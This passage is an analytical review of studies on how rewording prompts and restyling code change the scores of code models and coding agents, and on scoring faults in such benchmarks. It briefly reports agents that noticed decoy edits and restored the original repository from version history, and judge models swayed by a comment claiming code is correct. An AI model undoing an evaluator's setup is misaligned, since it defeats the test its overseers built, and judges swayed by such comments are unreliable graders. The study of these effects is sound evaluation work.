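Dead code (code that never runs) accounts for nearly all of the syntax group's drop in score. For six of the nine models on HumanEval, the score with dead code alone is the same as the score for all six syntax changes together. The other five changes do much less harm, so the drop doesn't show that these models have a general difficulty with syntax.

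Some of the dead code was probably invalid. One of the paper's examples puts `if False: break` before the function's first loop. Current versions of Python reject a `break` outside a loop even if it can never run, so no continuation of that prompt could pass the tests. It isn't clear how many prompts have this fault, but strong and weak models lost almost the same share of their scores (68% to 77% on HumanEval and 90% to 95% on MBPP), as they would if many of the prompts were impossible to complete correctly. Running the tests on the complete restyled solution would have exposed the problem.

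Other dead code was valid but confusing. In a task about converting numbers to another base, the half-written function had just opened a `while` loop, and the inserted code was another loop that runs zero times and contains `return ret`. CodeGen-16B-mono wrote only an empty line after it, presumably because the function looked finished. The resulting program never ends. A person might also be puzzled by such a prompt but would be unlikely to leave the function like that.

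Blank lines are a more realistic test, since programmers often add them. One HumanEval task is to square some entries of a list, cube others and leave the rest unchanged. When a blank line came just before the code that CodeGen-16B-mono had to write, the model omitted the branch for the unchanged entries. These models learned to continue text, and the blank line may have suggested that a block of code was complete. The figures for random blank lines are higher partly because the model had to pass all five versions.

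The effect of variable names depended on the model. Random names lowered InCoder-6B's HumanEval score by 53% but CodeGen-16B-mono's by only 14%. Naming conventions mattered much less. Switching the function's name from snake_case to camelCase lowered scores by an average of 3% on HumanEval and less than 1% on MBPP. In one example from the paper, CodeGen-16B-mono solved a task with the function name `remove_lowercase` but failed it with `removeLowercase`. The small average drops suggest that such failures were rare or were offset by successes on other tasks.

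### Java, C++ and JavaScript

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* repeats the experiment in three other languages. Three researchers each translated the HumanEval+ tests from Python into one of the languages, which raised the average number of tests per problem from about 7 to more than 700. The stronger tests also showed that some of the benchmark's own solutions were wrong or too slow, so the team modified 30 to 50 of them in each language.

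The team tested two versions each of InCoder and CodeGen, plus two more capable models, Magicoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The scores below are Magicoder's, in percent, for completing a half-written function. For the restyled prompts, a task counts as solved only if the model passes all five versions.

| Change | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 61 | 74 |
| Replace spaces with tabs, or the reverse | 81 | 48 | 71 |
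| Change the form of the documentation comment | 79 | 52 | 72 |
| Rename the most used variable `VAR_0` | 70 | 53 | 62 |
| Give it a random name | 68 | 48 | 60 |
| Swap `for` and `while` loops | 68 | 52 | 56 |
| Insert code that never runs | 4 | 13 | 9 |

The results for dead code again differ sharply from those for the other changes, and again the dead code may have broken some prompts. The paper's example is a `while (false)` loop in JavaScript, which is legal there, but Java compilers reject such a loop because its contents are unreachable. If the Java prompts contain one, a model could not have solved them however well it continued the function.

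The smaller drops are partly due to chance, because the models ran with some randomness and fixed changes, such as renaming a variable `VAR_0`, give five identical prompts. The lenient score reduces this problem because it requires only three passes out of five. Format changes lowered the strict scores of Magicoder and Qwen by 9% to 19% of their original values, depending on the language, while the change in their lenient scores ranged from a 3% loss to a 6% gain. Formatting therefore seems to have had little effect on how these two models usually performed.

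These group figures can't be compared directly with those from *ReCode*. The newer paper describes them as worst cases, but they match averages over the changes in each group. For example, it gives Magicoder 57% for the syntax group in Java, but a true worst case couldn't be above the 4% that Magicoder scored with dead code.

The extension confirms that every model does worse when it has to pass all versions of a prompt, and the drops were about the same with the old and new tests. It doesn't confirm that syntax is the main weakness. Changes to the description lowered Magicoder's score by 33% in Java, 32% in C++ and 41% in JavaScript. Changes to syntax lowered it by 34%, 26% and 29%, and dead code inflates those figures. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller drops either. In Java, for instance, changes to the description lowered the larger CodeGen model's score by 66% and the smaller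 one's by 56%.

The paper also calls Java the most robust of the three languages and C++ the most fragile. Under syntax changes, C++ was the most fragile for all four older models, but Java was the most robust for only two. Magicoder's performance dropped more from those changes in Java than in either of the other languages. The order seems to depend on the model as much as on the language.

### BenchPrism and shifting rankings

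A more recent tool, BenchPrism, automatically rewrites existing benchmarks in different coding styles so that evaluators can compare a model's scores across them. *The Stylistic Blind Spot*, which introduced it in 2026, covers several benchmarks, models and kinds of coding task. The effect of style on measured performance ranged from a 14.92% drop to a 7.51% rise, and it changed some models' rankings.

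The paper's abstract doesn't specify whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points. From a score of 50%, a relative drop of 14.92% leaves 42.5%, while a drop of 14.92 points leaves 35.1%. The two figures are also the extremes of many comparisons, so the typical change must be smaller. The models that changed places may have had nearly equal scores.

The rise in scores is still useful because it suggests that models can sometimes do better with a style other than the benchmark's own. If every new style had lowered scores, the most likely explanation would be that models had memorised the original code or that the rewriting had damaged it.

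Style can also mislead a model about code that it only reads. *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs* tested ten models on 92 pairs of equivalent Python snippets in which the more conventional version was measurably slower. Asked which version of each pair was faster, the best model was right 79% of the time, while a simple statistical classifier using 16 syntax features reached 92%. Every model got nearly all the pairs wrong for at least one kind of idiom, though which idiom varied between models. The models may have learned to associate conventional code with good code, even when the conventional code is slower.

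### How models' own style differs from developers'

The half-written functions in these experiments come from reference solutions written by people, and models tend to write in a different style. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, the source of the 24 types of style difference described earlier, Wang and colleagues had five models write ten programs for each of 230 Python tasks from open-source projects. They kept the programs that passed their tests and merged identical ones, which left 1,557. Only 73 of these matched the developer's solution in style.

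Removing those 73, along with the incorrect programs and a few with redundant code, left 1,179 programs. Three experienced Python programmers, who didn't know which model had written which program, compared these line by line with the developers' solutions. The 24 types include indentation, the amount of detail in comments, how values are assigned and how loops are structured.

The boundaries between types are not obvious. The programmers initially disagreed on an average of 37.6% of the labels in each batch and settled the differences by discussion. A second team might well have found a different number of types.

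The models' code differed from the developers' mostly in formatting and in the choice of expressions and statements. The models' styles were fairly similar to one another, except in formatting. Wang and colleagues don't treat the developers' style as the correct one, and they found the models' code and the developers' code about equally readable and concise. In their case studies, however, models failed to use basic Python functions and more advanced syntax that would have made the code shorter.

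If a model has its own coding style, it is harder to say which prompt is neutral. Code in a developer's style may already be slightly unfamiliar to the model, and restyling could move the prompt closer to the model's style or further from it. An evaluator could test this by having the model rewrite the reference solution in its own style, checking the rewrite with the tests, and including it as a variant.

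### Do models follow instructions about style?

*CodeAlignBench* (Mehralian, Shar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can write code in a requested style, rather than how it responds to the style of code it is given. Its style instructions came from 30 working developers, ten each for Python, Java and JavaScript. The developers compared pairs of programs that both worked, chose the one they preferred in each pair and wrote an instruction that would improve the other.

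The team compiled 228 instructions from the answers. Cosmetic instructions, such as "Use lowercase variable names", affect how the code looks. Structural ones require a particular construct, such as a list comprehension, which builds a list in a single expression. Semantic ones go beyond style and require a different algorithm, a faster program or fixes for errors.

For each programming problem, a model first writes a solution without any style instruction. A checker then selects instructions that apply to that solution, so that the model isn't told to avoid recursion if it never used any. In the follow-up setting, the model gets its solution back with an instruction to change it. In the predefined setting, the model gets the problem and the instruction together and writes a solution from scratch. A fixed rule or a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, checks whether the new program follows the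 instruction.

These are the shares of instructions that four of the ten models followed in Python, in percent. The first figure is for the predefined setting and the second for the follow-up setting, with margins of error of up to 11 points:

| Model | Cosmetic | Structural | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 79 | 90 / 96 | 77 / 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71 / 84 | 81 / 95 | 69 / 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 / 79 | 87 / 92 | 71 / 79 |
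| GPT-4o | 51 / 87 | 65 / 82 | 37 / 80 |

Oddly, GPT-5 could change an algorithm on request more reliably than it could change the look of its code. This may be partly because cosmetic instructions are vaguer. For example, people can disagree about whether a program's comments are necessary, but not about whether it uses a list comprehension.

All ten models did better in the follow-up setting. Mehralian and colleagues suggest that the earlier code gives the model helpful context, or that one instruction is easier to handle than a problem and an instruction together. Another possible explanation is that some of the instructions make little sense without existing code. For example, "Remove unused functions" is a clear request when a program already contains unused functions, but a confusing one before any code has been written. The predefined scores may therefore understate how well models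 follow a sensible style guide.

The judge is another source of error. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, was also one of the ten models under test, and it disagreed with the human verdict on four of 30 sampled instructions. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026) found that superficial variations in code made every model judge it tested give scores that were too high or too low, even when the judge wrote test cases first. A fixed rule is safer for instructions that a program can check, such as a naming convention.

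### Why correctness and style need separate scores

The success rate in *CodeAlignBench* records whether a program follows the instruction, and its ranking of models differs from their ranking by functional correctness. A single score that required both would be simpler to report, but it would hide what went wrong. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks with a style instruction, with these invented results:

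| Model | Works and follows the style | Only works | Only follows the style | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Models A and B both have a combined score of 60%. Model A writes working code 90% of the time and follows the instruction 60% of the time, while model B writes working code 60% of the time and follows the instruction 90% of the time. Most developers would prefer A, because an automatic formatter can correct indentation and line breaks in seconds, while somebody has to find and fix each fault in B's code.

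Separate scores also show when pursuing one goal makes the other worse. RobuNFR found that asking for more error handling could lower the share of programs that passed their tests. Wang and colleagues found that some prompts made code slightly more readable but less concise, and that such prompts sometimes reduced accuracy.

An evaluator must also decide which programs to include in the style score. Broken programs can be misleading, since a model could meet a request for short code by leaving out half the function. Counting only working programs avoids this, but then each model's style score covers a different set of tasks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the number of passing programs ranged from 189 to 570 out of 2,300 per model. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that every model solved, or report all four columns of the table above.

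## Are current coding agents sensitive to wording and code style?

Changing the style of a repository or a request usually changes a coding agent's success rate by only a few percentage points. It can have a larger effect on how much work the agent does and how closely it follows instructions that no test checks.

### What an agent can recover from

A model that writes a function in one attempt has only the prompt to work from. If it misreads "above the limit" as "at least the limit", the mistake stays in its answer. An agent given the same task in a real project can look at how other code uses the function, run the tests and try again if one fails, so its first misreading may not affect the final score.

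But an agent also has more ways to go wrong. It often finds code by searching for words from the request, so it can miss the right file if the code uses an unexpected name, and an early mistake can affect dozens of later steps. Runs are also expensive to repeat. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) cites an average of about four million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified.

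The same model can behave differently in another harness (the system prompt, tools and loop around it), so each result applies to the model in the harness tested.

### A language for rewriting repositories

Mahmud and colleagues vary the code that an agent reads and leave the request alone. They developed VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language whose programs take a repository and return a randomly rewritten copy. Every run gives a different copy, so a program defines a probability distribution over equivalent repositories. Slightly simplified, the program in their experiments is:

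```
T ~ choose(3, catalogue)
for t in T do
    p ~ unif(0, 1)
    F ~ scan(p)
    edit(t, F, 0.7)
```

The first line draws three transformations from a catalogue of 14. For each one, the program draws a probability p between 0 and 1 and builds a set of files F, which contains all the files that the official fix changes and each remaining source file with probability p. The last line applies the transformation at 70% of the places in F where it fits. Some copies therefore differ from the original in a few files and others almost everywhere. An evaluator who wants to leave the files that need fixing untouched can change the part of the program that selects F.

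Keeping the behaviour the same is harder in a repository than in a single function. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for strings, and the code that determines the type may be in another file. Some programs inspect their own local variables, so even adding an unused variable can change what they do. The tool skips any place where it can't establish that a change is safe. To test the tool, Mahmud and colleagues applied each transformation throughout three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed. They also ran each issue's tests on every copy before giving it to an agent, which might have caught the faulty dead code in *ReCode*.

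Six of the 14 transformations resemble ordinary refactoring, such as renaming local variables or swapping the sides of a comparison. Most of the others produce code that few people would write, such as a condition with `not not` in front of it. Two take a word from the issue description and insert an unused string or an empty method with that name, so an agent that searches for the word also finds useless code. The researchers had to limit the number of files with these decoys because agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original repository from its version history.

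Because the three transformations are drawn at random, only about 5% of the copies contain ordinary refactoring alone, and about 40% contain at least one decoy. The experiment measures the effect of a mixture of transformations, so it can't show how much ordinary differences in style matter. Mahmud and colleagues provide a version of the program with only the six refactorings but have not run it.

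### Small drops and unstable rankings

The experiment used 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran in two harnesses. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds a dozen other tools and can pass work to sub-agents. The two benchmarks, four models and two harnesses make 16 settings. Each agent attempted each issue 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 rewritten copies, for a total of 17,280 runs.

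One run per copy is reasonable for estimating an average, because a run on a new copy improves the estimate more than another run on an old one, just as new wordings improve it more than repeated runs.

Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 settings. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in six settings. These are the averages over the four models:

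| Benchmark and harness | Success in original repository | Drop after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| Verified, OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.7 points |
| Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| Pro, OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

The average drop over all 16 settings is 2.1 points, about a third of the largest drop. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are approximate and that a simple exact bound, with a margin of 7 to 8 points, would not confirm a drop in any setting. But that bound is very conservative. If rewriting had no effect, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing a drop in at least 13 of the 16 settings, so the overall effect is probably real even if the drops in individual settings are doubtful.

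They also report that three issues produced about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of issue, model and harness had an interval that excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about 20 such intervals if each missed the true value one time in twenty, although the miss rate is lower for issues that agents almost always solve. At least two of the 14 were improvements, one by 55 points.

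No model was the most robust in every setting. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of the four models with mini-SWE-agent (0.2 points) and the largest with OpenCode (5.2 points). On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop in the whole study with mini-SWE-agent but was the least affected model with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged robustness frontier" and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, harness and benchmark. They may be right, but each drop has a standard error of up to about two points, so chance would sometimes reverse the ranking of models whose drops differ by two or three points.

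The ranking of models by success rate stayed the same in three of the four combinations of harness and benchmark. In the fourth, only two models swapped places, and they had been 0.2 points apart.

The researchers chose issues that Opus 4.5 had already solved. This makes drops in score easier to detect, but it also leaves more room for scores to fall than to rise. The average drop on a full benchmark could be smaller, because an agent's score can't fall on issues it never solves.

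### More work for the same result

Rewriting the code affected cost more consistently than success. Among successful runs, agents cost more in all eight settings on SWE-bench Verified, by up to 23%, while the number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose with OpenCode but hardly changed with mini-SWE-agent. Some of the increase occurs because many of the transformations add lines, which gives the agent longer files to read. Opus with mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps on SWE-bench Verified after rewriting, but it wrote so much more in each step that its cost still rose by 4%.

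Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 runs closely. In one, Opus searched for a word from the issue and was misled by several decoys. In another, Kimi saw a test fail, wrongly blamed a string that the rewriting had split in two, and submitted its incorrect fix. Opus also tidied up strange code, which made its patch larger and riskier. The researchers picked many of the runs because they looked likely to show an effect, so these cases show how odd code can cause a failure but not how often it does.

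Trivedi and Schmitt compared more natural versions of a repository. They work for SonarSource, which makes the code analyser SonarQube, and they count code as cleaner if it breaks fewer of SonarQube's rules. They built six pairs of repositories, with the same behaviour within each pair. Agents created three of the pairs by making clean code messier, for example by duplicating logic and merging small functions into larger ones, and the other three by cleaning up messy code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner version and ten times on the messier one, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

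The pass rate was the same on clean and messy code. On clean code, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. SonarSource has an interest in showing that clean code helps, so the unchanged pass rate is the more convincing result. The comparison also tests more than code style, because a 2,800-line class differs from a set of small ones in structure as well as appearance.

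Agents may be more sensitive to code style in other kinds of work. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that rewriting code without changing its behaviour lowered agents' average success at analysing security flaws from 32.8% to 19.1%.

### Extra requests and mere rewordings

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) varied the instruction and kept the code fixed. They wrote 24 small programming tasks and 18 versions of the instruction, all finalized before the experiment. Six large open models and Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the tasks in two harnesses, Claude Code and the much simpler Pi, producing 4,644 valid runs.

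The plain prompt for one task describes a bug in a discount function, names the file to change, gives the acceptance criteria and the test command, and tells the agent to stop when the tests pass. Most of the main variants keep this text and add a sentence or two. The table shows how much reasoning the open models did compared with the plain prompt:

| Added text | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and choose the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times |
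| Think very deeply and verify every step | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Be certain beyond doubt and keep checking | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Make the smallest sufficient change and then stop | 0.5 to 1.2 times |
| The same requirements again, in other words | about 1.0 times |

Only the last addition, the repetition, leaves the request unchanged, and it had almost no effect. Even that isn't a full paraphrase, since the agent can still read the original text. The other additions ask for something new. If an agent develops several approaches because the prompt told it to, it is following instructions, and the extra reasoning doesn't show that it is sensitive to phrasing. In the runs that asked for several approaches, the agents typically considered three or four extra solutions and discarded about three of them.

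A follow-up experiment comes closer to a test of wording. Weinberger and Hozez wrote four paraphrases of each of the first three additions and tried them on three models. Every paraphrase increased reasoning, but the request for several approaches multiplied it by 3.0 in a concise version and by 6.7 in a wordy one. Additions of the same length without the request left reasoning at 0.96 to 1.05 times the original, so length alone did not cause the increase. The phrasing of a request may therefore double an agent's reasoning, unless the wordy version also asked for a more thorough comparison.

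These ratios depend heavily on the starting point. Asking Kimi K3, a newer model, for several approaches multiplied its reasoning by 16.6, but it had used a median of only 55 reasoning tokens with the plain prompt. Its total of 625 was still far below the 1,606 that the older Kimi generation used with the same request.

The extra reasoning brought no credible gain in success. Agents solved 96.5% of tasks with the plain prompt and 95.2% when asked for several approaches. Among the 39 matched comparisons with different results, 26 favoured the plain prompt. Success rose from 80.5% to 85.3% on combinations of task and model that looked harder, but most of these had only looked hard because of a few unlucky runs. When the researchers picked out the hard combinations using one set of runs and checked them on another, the plain prompt succeeded 98.3% of the time.

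The success rate was 96.5%, so no prompt could raise it by more than 3.5 points, and Weinberger and Hozez estimate that they could detect only differences of about 2.8 points or more. Each task involves fewer than four files, and hardly any require choosing between designs, where comparing approaches would be most likely to help. The study provides good evidence that added requests change effort, but very little evidence about whether rewording changes success.

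Both authors work for a company, PointFive, and their paper proposes a controller that would reduce the cost of agents, so they may have a commercial interest in finding waste. However, they registered their hypotheses in advance, confirmed the main effects on eight unseen tasks, and published their data.

The harness made a larger difference than any wording in the table. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as Pi, at similar success rates. The harness also changed how models responded to a prompt. Asking for certainty roughly quadrupled Sonnet 5's output in Claude Code, where the model kept repeating its checks.

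The lowest success rate in the benchmark, 83%, came from a variant that began "Something in this project is producing wrong results" and left out the acceptance criteria. That prompt is shorter and more casual than the plain one, but it also contains much less information.

### Formal issues and casual requests

Most SWE-bench descriptions are detailed bug reports, whereas people often send a coding agent a single sentence. *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, uses patterns from real interactions with developers to turn benchmark issues into such requests. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealSWE* that these rewrites change several properties of the description at once. A lower score could therefore come from the casual style, missing information, or both.

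To separate these causes, Kim and colleagues first studied 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and at most added a detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro were that sparse. The real requests were also casual in tone 87% of the time, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

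GPT-5.4 then sorted the sentences of each benchmark description into categories, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug, and rewrote them in a casual style. Separating the categories let the researchers remove one at a time. Two people checked samples from each step, and a second model checked every task. Based on the second model's checks, the researchers dropped 22 tasks, leaving 381. Seven models attempted each task three times using mini-SWE-agent.

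With realistic requests, which were both casual and sparse, every model solved fewer tasks. The drops ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 points and averaged 6.4. For four of the models, Kim and colleagues also measured the effect of each change separately. The table gives the average change at each step, in percentage points:

| Step | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Make the style casual but keep all the information | 0.0 | −1.8 |
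| Remove background details | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Remove the desired behaviour (bugs) or the motivation (features) | −8.0 | −3.4 |

Most of the loss therefore came from missing information. For bug fixes, removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered all four models' scores by 7.1 to 8.9 points. Background details, such as reproduction steps and information about the software environment, made little difference on average, although they take up a lot of space in a typical bug report.

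None of the eight comparisons of style alone was statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that style has no systematic effect. That seems right for bug fixes, but for feature requests, three of the four models did worse with the casual style. The average loss was 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 judging by the spread between runs, so a small effect is quite likely. The cause could be the casual tone or a detail that GPT-5.4 lost in rewriting.

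When a developer reports only that something is broken, an agent may make a reasonable repair that fails because the tests expect a different one. Even the original task descriptions can omit details that the tests require. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to find tests that require something the task never states, and flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro.

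The ranking of the seven models changed slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, but that figure is based on counting a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeed. By average success rate, MiMo V2.5 Pro went from one point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to half a point ahead, a shift of only 1.5 points.

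### One rule in four sentences

Developers often give agents standing instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the end of this file in 86 benchmark tasks. The rule requires the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function that the agent adds or changes. They wrote it in four ways and ran each version three times per task. The table shows how often the agent marked every function correctly, in percent:

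| Form of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78 | 72 | 7 |
| The same, with a reason | 77 | 49 | 20 |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment…" | 64 | 36 | 1 |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment…" | 71 | 17 | 0 |

The two Claude models ran in Claude Code, and gpt-oss-120b ran in another harness, qwen-code. A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never followed the rule in any form.

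The direct and conditional versions ask for the same thing, yet Sonnet 5 followed the direct version twice as often. Opus 5 was less sensitive, with a gap of 14 points. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook conditional rules more easily because they first have to judge whether the condition applies. The "never" version is harder to interpret because it can also mean that the agent must not touch functions that lack the comment, which would make many repairs impossible. The version with a reason adds information, so it isn't a strict paraphrase.

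These differences are far larger than the effects of style on success in *RealSWE*. One possible reason is that the benchmark's tests don't check for the comment. A failed test may alert an agent that it has misread a bug report, but no test fails when it leaves out the comment. Each form of the rule also had only one wording, so a gap between two rows could come from some other feature of those sentences. The rule is also artificial, and an agent might more reliably follow one that obviously matters, such as a ban on publishing passwords.

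Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are fairly recent, but stronger models have since appeared, and the available evidence for some of those comes from outside programming. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent alien creatures and scores how much they differ from familiar life. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 across six wordings of the request. Some of that spread is probably chance, since there were only ten responses for each rewording.

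## Does a score change reveal a weak model or a faulty test?

When a rewording lowers a score, the model may have misunderstood a clear request. But the new prompt may also ask for something different, or the scoring script may have rejected a working program. Some of the largest reported drops probably come from faults in the test, and fairly simple checks can find most of those faults.

### Five rival explanations

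An evaluator should first use repeated runs to rule out sampling noise. If the change is real, there are at least five explanations to consider besides a weakness in the model:

| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The new wording describes a different program | "Largest" becomes "smallest" | Write the program that the new wording literally asks for and run the original tests on it |
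| The new wording leaves out something the tests require | A request for the volume of a triangular prism no longer mentions triangles | Put the detail back into the new wording and see whether the score recovers |
| The scoring script can't find or run the answer | The model puts its code in an unexpected format | Read a sample of the failures, and send a correct program through the whole script |
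| The grader reacts to something other than correctness | A judge model trusts a comment that claims the code is correct | Give the grader the same program in several styles |
| The model remembered the original prompt | The model recites a solution from its training data | Change the task slightly, write new tests and see whether the model still gives the old solution |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same prompt. For example, a complete rewrite might lose a detail and also make a memorised problem harder to recognise.

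### Right answers marked as wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored most of the results in two ways. The traditional method depended on the benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, a script compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. For questions about stories, the script counted the words an answer shared with the reference, so "Fifty years" got half marks when the reference was "50 years". In the other method, a language model judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

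On a set of science exam questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when a script compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points with the script and half a point with the judge. One template told the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probability of an option at that point is probably a poor guide to what it would choose.

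The rankings of the same four open models also became steadier. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on the science questions, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a harder set.

Scoring errors also don't explain all of the variation. People graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark in all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. So the template does affect individual answers, even if the changes mostly cancel out in the average.

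None of the six benchmarks involves code. The closest is MATH, where the script already recognised equivalent formulas and the two scoring methods gave almost the same rank correlation (0.96). Tests of code are similar because they also accept a right answer in many forms. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often such scoring goes wrong in *DS-1000*, a benchmark of 1,000 data-science problems. They reviewed 2,800 generated programs by hand and found that 1.8% of the accepted programs were incorrect and 0.5% of the rejected ones were correct. Errors that rare can't produce a ten-point drop unless the rewording makes them much more common.

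A rewording can change the score without changing the quality of the code if it changes the form of the reply. Before any test can run, the script has to find the code in the reply, and the code has to use the expected function name and input format. This step may have failed for o3-mini's plain prompt in the study by Jadhav and colleagues. Hua and colleagues' argument therefore applies to code mainly between the model's reply and the first test.

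### Half-words in the code

The HumanEval results from Brittlebench are a likely example. Romanou and colleagues found that typos, split words and similar noise lowered two models' scores almost to zero because the models copied the noise into their programs. The same kinds of noise had much less effect on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Llama-3.3-70B's score there fell only from 53.8% to 50.5%, so the model could evidently still read most of the damaged English.

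HumanEval prompts contain code as well as English, and splitting words does the most harm in the code. If the parameter `number` becomes `numbe r`, a person can still tell what the function should do, but the code now has a syntax error. If the scoring script joins the prompt to the model's continuation before running it, as is usual for HumanEval, no continuation can pass.

The scores fit this explanation. Qwen-32B averaged 0.9% with word-level noise. If that average covers all six kinds of noise, the model can't have scored above about 5.5% with any of them. Yet one of the six only adds spaces around punctuation, a change that lowered the same model's score on multiple-choice questions by 0.1 points.

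Even the score without noise looks suspiciously low. Qwen-32B solved 37.2% of HumanEval, whereas *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* reports 82.3% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The test script may have been rejecting working programs before the researchers added any noise.

Romanou and colleagues checked whether noise removed crucial information, but apparently only for the six multiple-choice benchmarks. For code, an evaluator could attach the reference solution to each altered prompt and run the tests. If the reference solution fails, the evaluator should repair the prompt or leave it out. The evaluator could also add noise only to the docstring, or let the model write the whole function, including its first line.

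### Judges that trust a comment

A judge model can assess a program without running it, but it may react to the program's style. For *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, researchers collected working and faulty solutions to beginner-level contest problems and altered them without changing what they do. The judges saw only the problem and the program. These are the percentages of Java programs that two of them judged correctly:

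| Change to the program | GPT-4o, working | GPT-4o, faulty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| Add a comment that the code is correct | 91.8 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 65.5 |
| Replace variable names with random letters | 84.8 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Add comments that describe the wrong task | 59.8 | 78.5 | 43.2 | 86.3 |

Random names made Claude more likely to accept both working and faulty programs. With equal numbers of each, its acceptance rate would rise from 38% to 48%, although renaming doesn't change what a program does. Researchers who used Claude as the judge in a study of code style would conclude that meaningless names improve code.

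The largest effect in the table, GPT-4o's drop of 26.7 points, comes from comments that describe the wrong task. These comments are false information more than a change in style, and they might confuse a human reviewer too. The random names, however, don't misdescribe the task.

Using judges remedies the rigid scoring of short answers, but these results mean it isn't a good replacement for running code. The results don't contradict Hua and colleagues, whose judges had the easier job of comparing an answer with a reference.

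### Missing and contradictory requirements

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, damaged task descriptions on purpose. They had GPT-4 write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each description in HumanEval and MBPP. Five researchers reviewed the results and corrected those that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended defect. Seven models then wrote code, and the original tests judged it. Averaging the models' pass@1 scores gives:

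| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

The triangular prism in the earlier table is one of their examples. Given the instruction without the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that takes the base area as an input, which is a sensible way to calculate the volume of any prism. Given the ambiguous version, which described "a three-sided form stretched across a distance", the model calculated only the area of a triangle. That seems more like a failure of understanding, though the phrase would puzzle many people.

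Contradictory descriptions had the lowest scores, but those scores hardly measure programming skill. If a description makes two incompatible demands, the tests can enforce at most one, and a model that follows the other will fail. A developer would ask which one was meant, but the models got no credit for asking. A separate test measured whether they could tell clear descriptions from unclear ones, and the best result was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is better evidence of a weakness than the failed tests are, because the models had a fair chance to answer correctly.

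The size of a drop also depends on how much the evaluator removes from the prompt. Four models appear both in this study and in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, with similar scores on the original HumanEval. Incomplete descriptions lowered their scores by an average of 20 points in this study and 11 in the other, which removed only one requirement per prompt. TaskEval's removal of worked examples raises the same problem.

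### Why LiveCodeBench scores hardly fell

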